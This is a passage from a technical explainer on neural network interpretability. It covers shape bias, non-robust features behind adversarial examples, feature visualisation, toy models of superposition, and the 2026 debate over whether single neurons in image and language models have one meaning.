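If J falls from 2 to 1, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurred images with warped images at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all.

This may not be the final answer, because blur also harms shape. In a representative setting, it reduced one of Jiang and colleagues' two shape measures to 57 per cent of its original value. The damage score also depends on the chosen measurements, and there is no neutral unit for comparing a blur with a distortion.

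Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, test shape recognition without pitting shape against texture. They generated pairs of images in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model can therefore tell the two animals apart only by how the pieces are arranged. It gets a point only if it recognises both, and with nine categories the chance of guessing both is 1 in 81.

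Two models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 75 and 76 per cent, scored 78 and 24 per cent on this test. The higher scorer on this test was trained to match images with text, and the other was trained on class labels. Training on repainted images, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on scores. Lu and colleagues found something similar with shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images identified 14 per cent of them, GPT-4o 15 per cent, and the best network trained on gradually clearer images 36 per cent. A high shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises whole shapes.

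### Useful features that people can't see

People can name features like shape and texture, but a useful feature can also be invisible. For example, suppose images have 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Images of class A contain a faint checkerboard that raises half the pixels by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01. Images of class B contain the reverse pattern.

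Nobody would notice the checkerboard, but a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights of 1 and −1 that match the pattern, separates the classes almost perfectly. The sum averages 100 for class A and −100 for class B, with a standard deviation of 20. It is also fragile, since changing each pixel by 0.02 turns one pattern into the other.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such patterns non-robust features and argue that ordinary photographs are full of them. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after a tiny, deliberate change. Many people regarded these as simple malfunctions. The experiment that made the case against this view works as follows:

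1. Take a trained network and a photograph, for example of a cat.
2. Pick another class, such as "dog", and adjust the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the image as a dog. A person still sees a cat.
3. Save the altered image with the label "dog".
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

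To a person, the images in the new training set look mislabeled, but the network trained on them classified ordinary photographs well. A network that had learned only from the visible animals should have failed. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of dogs and help to identify them.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In the first, the new class was random, so the visible animal gave no information about the label. In the second, the visible features predicted the new label but were misleading. If every cat is relabelled "dog", for example, a network could learn to call anything that looks like a cat a dog, and would then fail on normal photographs. The network trained on this second version still learned enough from the invisible patterns to generalise to normal photographs.

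Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the robust features. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much harder to fool. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of this research, robust features are closer to the ones people recognise.

Two replies limit the conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, and argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples are bugs, because they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and don't use non-robust features at all.

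Neither reply solves the basic problem for interpretability, which is that a neuron that detects one of these patterns could have a single, precise meaning and still look like noise to every observer.

### Can people predict a neuron's response?

Researchers can also test whether a picture explains a neuron by asking people who have seen it to predict which new images will activate the neuron. Borowski and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants first saw reference images for a neuron, either synthetic ones from feature visualisation or natural photographs that strongly activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

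Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with natural ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64 per cent of cases with synthetic images and 84 per cent with natural ones. They were also faster and more confident with natural images. The advantage held across most layers, and for both experts and lay people. This was a poor result for feature visualisation, because Borowski and colleagues had included the natural photographs only as a simple baseline.

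The synthetic images clearly help, but people could score even 92 per cent without understanding the neuron. Suppose it responds to fur and most of its reference photographs show dogs. A participant who thinks it detects dogs will still correctly choose the photograph of a dog.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that removes this shortcut and gave it to 323 online participants. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more strongly. If the photograph showed a dog, matching it to other pictures of dogs didn't help, because both copies showed the same dog. Participants had to know whether the neuron depended on, for example, the head or the fur.

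### How a visualisation can mislead

A synthetic image shows only a neuron's strongest response, and the neuron can behave quite differently on all other inputs. Consider a neuron that computes

a(x) = (1 − s(x)) × dog(x) + s(x) × bottle(x)

Here s(x) is 0 for photographs and 1 for images with the fine noise that the search tends to produce. The dog detector's output goes up to 10 and the bottle detector's up to 20. On every photograph, this neuron is a dog detector. But the search starts from random pixels, where s(x) is 1 and only the bottle detector contributes to the output, so it ends with a noisy picture of a bottle. That picture does produce the neuron's highest activation, but it is unrelated to what the neuron detects in photographs.

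Someone could build this to hide a neuron's function. Ordinary training might also produce a milder version, since it doesn't control how neurons respond to noise.

Knowing where a function peaks tells us only that its value is no higher anywhere else. Two neurons can peak at the same image and still respond differently to every photograph. In the two-pixel camera, we could infer the weights from the peak because we already knew that the neuron computed a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. We have no such simple formula for a deep neuron, so we need to check an interpretation based on a synthetic image against the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs.

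### Do selective neurons matter more?

If a network relies mainly on neurons that are easy to label, removing those neurons should harm its performance the most. Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this idea in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each neuron's class selectivity, which is high if the neuron responds mainly to one class, and then removed neurons from networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet.

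Selective neurons were about as important as unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective neurons were somewhat less important, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

This can be consistent with the ski resort result in the previous section, where the neurons that mattered most detected snow and mountains, because Bau and colleagues measured the damage to recognition of one kind of scene. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If a neuron affects only one of ten equally common classes, removing it can reduce overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 classes the limit is 0.1 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a specialised neuron matters.

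Redundancy also complicates ablation, because if two neurons both detect cats, removing either one may change nothing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe later work that removed neurons cumulatively and found that selectivity was beneficial. They also point out that ablation can only test a trained network, so it can't show whether the network needed selective neurons to learn.

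*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a test of whether networks need class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of image. The test added a term to the training objective that penalised this selectivity. Networks didn't need to learn selective neurons, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. This weakens the case for explaining a network through its most selective neurons. It is weaker evidence about readable neurons in general, because a neuron for fur responds to many classes of animal and would count as unselective although its meaning is clear.

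Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed networks throughout training and found that selective neurons were important in the first few passes through the data, though ablating neurons only after training would not reveal this.

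## Why a network might store more features than it has neurons

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this happens because networks have more useful features to represent than neurons. Language models contain a little information about people who are barely famous, including several of these researchers, whose names presumably make up far less than a millionth of the training text. A neuron for one such person would be inactive almost all the time. If the network instead stores many rare features along overlapping directions, they will interfere with each other only when several are present at once. A small network could then approximate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

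To find out whether training ever produces such a code, they built a network small enough to inspect completely and trained it on artificial data whose features they knew.

### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number x_i is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, so at S = 0.95 each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to restore it:

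h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written W_i, is the direction that stands for feature i, and h is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its value. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to store it. It then adds an adjustable number b_i, called the bias, and the ReLU turns negative results into 0. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

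|W_i|² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

where the sum covers all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The second is interference, which disappears only if W_i is at right angles to the directions of all the other features present. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

over all inputs and features. I_i is the importance of feature i, or how much an error on it costs.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions for storing 20 features, each 30 per cent less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present, but as the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important features.

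### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with weights of 1 and −1, so h = x1 − x2. ReLU(h) estimates the first feature and ReLU(−h) estimates the second. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the methods based on it, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the case where each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The table assumes that each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

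| x1 | x2 | Share of inputs | h | ReLU reading of x1 | ReLU reading of x2 | Best linear reading of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU readings are wrong only in the last row, where the features cancel out. This happens in 0.25 per cent of all inputs, or about 2.6 per cent of those with at least one feature present. If p is the probability that a feature is present, the ReLU reading explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the feature's variance. This share is 95 per cent here and approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

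A linear reader can only compute c + ah. With a = 1, it would respond fully to x1 but also return about −1 whenever x2 was present. With a = 0, it would ignore both features. The best compromise is a = 0.5, which explains half the variance however rare the features are. The ReLU does better because it responds to positive values of h and ignores negative ones. Linear probes are linear readers, so a low probe score doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

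### When sharing pays

Sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of p² on each feature, or 0.005 in total at p = 0.05. If the network stores only x1 and always reads x2 as 0, the total error is p, or 0.05, ten times as much.

The comparison changes if x2 is less important. Suppose x1 has an importance of 1 and x2 an importance of I. Dropping x2 then costs Ip, while sharing costs (1 + I)p², so sharing is better when

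p < I / (1 + I)

For equally important features, the threshold is 50 per cent. If x2 is a tenth as important as x1, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, so it is best to drop x2 when each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs and to store it when each is present in 8 per cent. At the threshold, the best weight for x2 jumps straight from 0 to −1.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. They mostly found the same abrupt changes between dropping the second feature, having it share the dimension and giving it the whole dimension. They call these phase changes, by analogy with ice melting. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reported an exact calculation for the version without biases, which showed that some of the borders between outcomes are gradual. He also found a fourth outcome when both features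 are common and important. Both weights are then about 0.71, so the network responds to both features but doesn't distinguish between them.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

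Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. In the two-feature example, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values clustered around a few fractions, each of which matched a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
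| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle works much like the pair. Its three directions are 120 degrees apart, so one feature with value 1 produces readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the two false ones. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, so no method of reading the features could distinguish this case from one where none are present. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions also produce positive false readings, which the network needs a negative bias to suppress.

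The shapes may be peculiar to this toy model. Elhage and colleagues find them almost too elegant to be true. Shi and colleagues point out that a similar model with a quadratic function instead of the ReLU tends to put many features in one large overlapping group. Correlations between the features also change the shapes.

The hidden layer described so far has no ReLU, so nothing favors aligning features with individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. When the features were common, each neuron stored one feature. As they became rarer, more neurons stored several, and a single network could contain both kinds of neuron.

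In a related network, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron almost all come from its main feature, while its weaker activations are much more mixed. A researcher who looked only at the images that activate the neuron most strongly would miss this pattern.

### How many features a layer can hold

Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of the overlaps W_i · W_j, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, total at least n(n − m)/m. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 1.5. The triangle reaches it, since each of its six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

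How much overlap a network can tolerate depends on how it reads the features and how many are present at once. Shi and colleagues compare two guarantees that hold for every combination of up to k features, where k is the largest number present in any input. The first is for a single linear map that reads all the features to within a fixed error. The second is for sparse optimisation, which takes each input separately and searches for a small set of features that would produce the observed activations.

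| Reader | Dimensions needed, apart from constant factors | Change if k rises from 10 to 100, with a million features | Change if n rises from one to two million, with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n | 100 times as many | 5% more |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) | 8 times as many | 6% more |

The number of neurons needed grows with the square of k, but doubling n hardly changes it. A layer can therefore store a vast number of features if few of them are ever present together. Garg and others (2026) also proved that a linear map can't do much better, at least while k is very small compared with n. Both guarantees require well-chosen directions, and neither describes what the next layer of a real network can do, because that layer applies a function such as a ReLU to weighted sums. No general formula exists for readers of this type.

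Claims that a layer can hold exponentially many features assume that the number of features active at once stays fixed. If each feature is instead present independently with probability p, the number active at once grows with the total, and the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a layer then needs at least about p log(1/p) dimensions per feature, up to a constant factor. This is 0.15 at p = 0.05 and 0.007 at p = 0.001, so a layer has room for about 22 times as many of the rarer features.

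### Computing with overlapping features

A network must also compute new features from the ones it has stored, which is harder. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which could now be negative. This normally takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons approximated the absolute values of more than 40 features.

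"Toy Models of Superposition" describes how a small network can use the same neuron to help compute the absolute values of two inputs, a and b. The neuron might compute ReLU(2a − 0.5b), with output weights of 0.5 for |a| and 2 for |b|. If a is 0 and b is −1, the neuron outputs 0.5, which gives the correct value of 1 for |b| and a small error of 0.25 for |a|. If a is 1 and b is 0, it outputs 2, which gives the correct value of 1 for |a| but gives 4 instead of 0 for |b|. A second neuron therefore pushes the output for |b| far below zero whenever a is positive, and the final ReLU turns the result into 0.

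Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing features can require many more neurons than storing them. In one of their tasks, a network must report, for each pair of inputs on a list, whether both are present. If only a few inputs are present at once, the number of answers a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. But a network of fixed depth that can be set up for any such list can compute at most roughly m²/log m answers, because its weights have to specify the list and each layer has only about m² weights of limited precision. A network built for one particular list may need far fewer neurons.

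Hänni and others (2024) found an efficient design for the related task of detecting every possible pair among n inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and becomes active only if at least two of them are present. A particular pair can be detected by averaging the neurons connected to both of its members. The number of neurons grows only as log⁸ n, but Shi and colleagues put that at about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the result has little bearing on networks of practical size. Hänni and others also show that even layers with random weights contain readable information about every pair. A successful probe for "both present" is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature for it.

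### The dispute over compressed computation

Ordinary training may not find such solutions. Braun and others (2025) seemed to have a clear example where it did, a network that computed ReLU(x) for 100 features with only 50 neurons. Its average error per feature was below 0.083, the error of a network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Part of the input bypassed the neurons and became slightly mixed on the way. This made the task equivalent to learning

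y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of small weights that mix the features together. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they took a network trained with the mixing and continued its training without it. Within limits, more mixing led to a greater advantage. The network had apparently gained by fitting Mx, not by computing 100 functions. The "probably" in the title is fair, since a solution that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone reproduced only part of the advantage.

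Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, it computed all 100 approximately. An example shows why the loss might matter. Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or compute both with errors of 0.8. Ignoring one feature gives a lower total with squared errors (1 versus 1.28), but accepting errors on both gives a lower total with fourth powers (0.82 versus 1).

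In the network trained this way, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the experimenters moved one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network used the shared code, although its outputs were about 19 per cent too weak. Ordinary training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it did so depended on the loss, at least for this task.

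### Other reasons for mixed neurons

A shortage of neurons is only one possible cause of mixed neurons. In a rotated code, every neuron is mixed even though the features' directions are at right angles to each other. Some neurons may look mixed only because researchers have misread them, a possibility that came up again in October 2026.

Features can also come to share a neuron by accident during training. Lecomte and others (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes gave two features their largest weight on the same neuron. A penalty that favours few active neurons, or noise in the activations, then kept both features on that neuron, so training strengthened both weights.

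A fourth cause is that some features are useful to each other. The original toy model mostly used independent features, but words in a text are strongly related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on WikiText-103, a standard text collection. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which common words appeared in a passage, so the researchers still knew what the features were.

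In this network, related words had similar directions. "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which was usually right because the two words often appear together. If a passage mentioned every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. The months formed a circle in calendar order, since each month appears most often with its neighbours. A linear reader explained 98 per cent of the variance in the month words, far above the 50 per cent limit in the two-feature example, which applies because the two features there are independent.

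The word "Beatles" is a more extreme case. When Prieto and colleagues switched on this word alone, the network hardly detected it. The network did much better in real passages, and the other words improved the reading in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages that did not mention the band, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

These arrangements were most common when the hidden layer was very narrow or when training included weight decay, a small penalty on large weights like the one Rumelhart and colleagues used to make the family-tree network readable. The penalty favours these arrangements because they need less weight. If the network filters out interference, each of its n directions needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n, compared with only about m if it exploits the correlations. As the layer became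 wider, the months' directions moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared.

Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features, on a smaller scale. Their networks stored co-occurring features at right angles where possible and close together otherwise, and tended to give opposite directions to features that never appeared together. To an observer, a neuron that responds to both "December" and "Christmas" hardly seems polysemantic, whereas one that responds to both cats and cars does. But an experimenter who adds the direction for "December" will also raise the reading for "Christmas", and this effect is part of how the network works.

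According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the mixed neurons in a trained model.

### Can the original features be recovered?

If a network stores its features along overlapping directions, a researcher would like to get them back without knowing in advance what they are. Identifiability theory studies when the data determine the answer. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine several results into an optimistic argument:

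1. A set of hidden features z, such as the objects in a scene, generates the data. A network trained to classify the data represents these features up to a linear transformation, so its activations are Φz for some fixed table of weights Φ.
2. If few features are present at once, sparse coding can recover them from the activations, apart from their order and scale.
3. Since nobody knows the true features, tests of how well people understand the recovered ones show whether the method has worked.

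The second step is easiest to picture with two features and two neurons. If the features are rare, most inputs contain at most one of them, so most activations lie along two lines through the origin. Each line is the direction of one feature, and researchers can find both lines without knowing what the features mean. If both features were always present, the activations would usually form a cloud without such lines, and many pairs of directions would describe it equally well.

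The theorem behind the first step makes demanding assumptions. It requires data generated in a particular way and a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. It also requires exactly as many dimensions as features, but superposition is necessary only when there are more features than dimensions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this mismatch in *From superposition to sparse codes*, a preprint of the same argument. They add that the theorem usually describes features that are all present to some degree, whereas the second step needs features that are mostly absent.

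The guarantee for the second step has the form m > k log(n/k), but it assumes that the researcher already knows Φ. In practice, researchers must estimate Φ and the features together, and the search can end in a solution that is only locally optimal. The sparse autoencoders they commonly use for this also have encoders that are too simple to match the guarantee.

The third step assumes that a true feature is easier to understand than a mixture of features. This seems plausible for Klindt and colleagues' examples, elephants and pink balls, but not for the faint patterns that image classifiers use and people can't see.

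### From toy networks to large models

Superposition produces mixed neurons in toy networks, but other causes produce them too, so finding mixed neurons in a large network doesn't show that it is full of superposition. In the toy model, the experimenters chose the number of features, how rare they were and how much each one mattered, but all three are unknown for a large trained model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry would be the same.

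Some evidence comes from the output layer of language models, where we can reasonably treat each vocabulary entry as a feature. Liu and others (2025) used a toy model with strong superposition to predict that loss should fall as 1/m, where m is the network's width. In openly available language models, it fell roughly as 1/m^0.91. The match is encouraging, but the supporting measurements of feature overlap cover only the output layer, and the rate could have other explanations.

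Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition in other layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and calculated each direction's share p_i of the total activation. Their estimate of the number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If four directions have equal shares, the feature count F is 4, so a layer with two neurons would hold two features per neuron. In toy models, estimates made this way correlated strongly (0.94) with the known amount of superposition.

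In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, so networks trained to resist such examples should have less superposition. Bereska and colleagues used F to test this prediction and found that such training reduced F for hard tasks or small networks, but could increase it for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity. The prediction may be wrong, or F may measure something other than superposition, because it counts directions found by the sparse autoencoder, and these may not be the network's own features.

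## Whether single neurons in language models have one meaning

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Each layer moves information between tokens and then runs each token's list through a set of neurons. Each neuron computes its activation from the list, multiplies its own fixed set of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the list. Researchers can interpret a neuron by studying the text that activates it or the effect of what it adds.

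Early results cast doubt on the idea that each neuron has one meaning. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which have no obvious connection.

### Descriptions written by another model

GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to examine by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI therefore gave the job to a newer model, GPT-4. For each neuron, the procedure was:

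1. Show GPT-4 several passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at every token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 only the description and some new passages, and ask it to estimate the activation at every token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the estimated and the real activations.

Half of the new passages activated the neuron strongly and half were random. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0.7 means the estimates explain about half the variance in the activations. Bills and colleagues found 5,203 neurons (1.7 per cent) that scored above 0.7, but only 732 (0.2 per cent) did so on random passages alone.

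A neuron can fail this test even if it has a clear meaning. Suppose it activates on the word before "boat", and the description is "mentions of boats". In the sentence "They lowered the last boat slowly", the real activation is 10 on "last" and 0 elsewhere, while the estimate is 10 on "boat" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is −0.2, although the description has the right topic and the estimate is off by only one word. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing wasn't the only problem. But those descriptions went through the same second step, which could have introduced the same kind of error.

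Other tests are easier to pass. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to sort 20 pieces of text into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. A description like "mentions of boats" would probably do well here, because the exact word no longer matters. Neurons in a network designed to have few active at once scored 0.866, which was 43 per cent better than an ordinary network with the same loss. That implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary network. Guessing would give 0.5.

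### Descriptions that depend on the text

A description can also fit one collection of text and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated single units of BERT, a language model from Google. A unit's top sentences in one collection often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in a second collection shared a different one. Each collection covers only a small part of the sentences possible in English, so a researcher who had used just one would have arrived at a simple and wrong description.

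The units were entries in the vectors that represent words, and Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect features to line up with single entries in those vectors. The illusion may therefore be weaker for the neurons discussed in the rest of this section, but it is still a good reason to test every description on text from a different source.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect more than 100 features of text, limiting each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one. If a probe with one neuron does almost as well as a probe with all the neurons, that neuron carries most of the information about the feature. The early layers mostly spread features over several neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated phrases. The middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to only one kind of context, such as French text.

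These results suggest that both kinds of neuron exist in the same model. But a successful one-neuron probe shows only that the neuron distinguishes French from the other text in the test. The neuron might also respond to something the test didn't include, so the probe can't prove that the neuron has only one meaning.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in an image network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Neuron 4e:55, named for channel 55 of layer 4e, responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, listed its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper rejected the idea that the neuron detects a subtle feature common to these images, because feature visualisation produced cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny cars. Popular accounts such as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's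 Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later used the neuron to explain why researchers couldn't read a network neuron by neuron.

Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, changed his mind on 15 October 2026. He had also started the OpenAI project that described GPT-2 XL's neurons, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and his colleagues had misread the main evidence for polysemanticity. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Cammarata recalls looking again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking what one thing the neuron might detect. Within seconds he saw a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

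Other images fit this interpretation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Cammarata says the network has more than a hundred similar neurons, each responding to a pose or outline that different objects share.

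He revised the essay on 30 October. The new version, HeadTopics reports, clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they have in common. This is a more modest claim. If the neuron responds more to a V-shaped cat than to an equally V-shaped flame, "V shape" only partly describes what it detects.

Cammarata also withdraws the other famous example from *Zoom In*, in which the network seemed to spread its car feature over several neurons for dogs. In 2020, he and Olah thought later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. He now says no later neuron does so, and that he never saw another circuit of this kind.

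### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, is that a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and the last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

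Superposition would group features differently from recursive generalisation. In the toy model with independent features, what features mean hardly affects which ones share a dimension, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Recursive generalisation groups things that the network treats as similar, which makes the grouping informative.

One neuron in a large language model seemed at first to have more than one meaning. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the web addresses, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This is good detective work, but a patient observer can find links between many unrelated things, so the neuron may still have more than one meaning.

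Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same. He then judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, it isn't obvious why more efficient learning with the same number of neurons would have fixed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

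These experiments concern one family of image networks, and Cammarata judged the neurons himself. The two explanations also overlap more than the essay suggests. A network with too few dimensions may store related features close together, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas". A shortage of neurons could therefore still explain a neuron with related meanings, though such a neuron is evidence against the idea that networks pack features together arbitrarily.

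### What the audits counted

Cammarata also reports new audits of language models, which he calls preliminary. They look like a huge improvement on the result from 2023.

| Year | Model | Units | Criterion | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | Correlation above 0.7 between estimated and real activations | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
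| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The 70 per cent figure comes from Hindustan Times, and the other two come from the essay. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about another 7 per cent of the poles had two related functions, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one side of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. In models like Qwen, the activation is the product of two separately computed numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A positive activation adds the neuron's fixed set of numbers to the running list, and a negative one subtracts it. Examining the two sides separately is reasonable, but it makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only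 81 per cent of neurons have one job on each side.

Even the two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things. In 2023, a description had to predict how strongly the neuron activated on each token, including in random text. In 2026, the neuron only had to have one main meaning. A neuron can meet the second criterion but not the first, as the "boat" example shows. As Mowshowitz points out, interpretability has not risen from 1.7 to 90 per cent on the same measure. With a sample of 500, the margin of error is only about 4 percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

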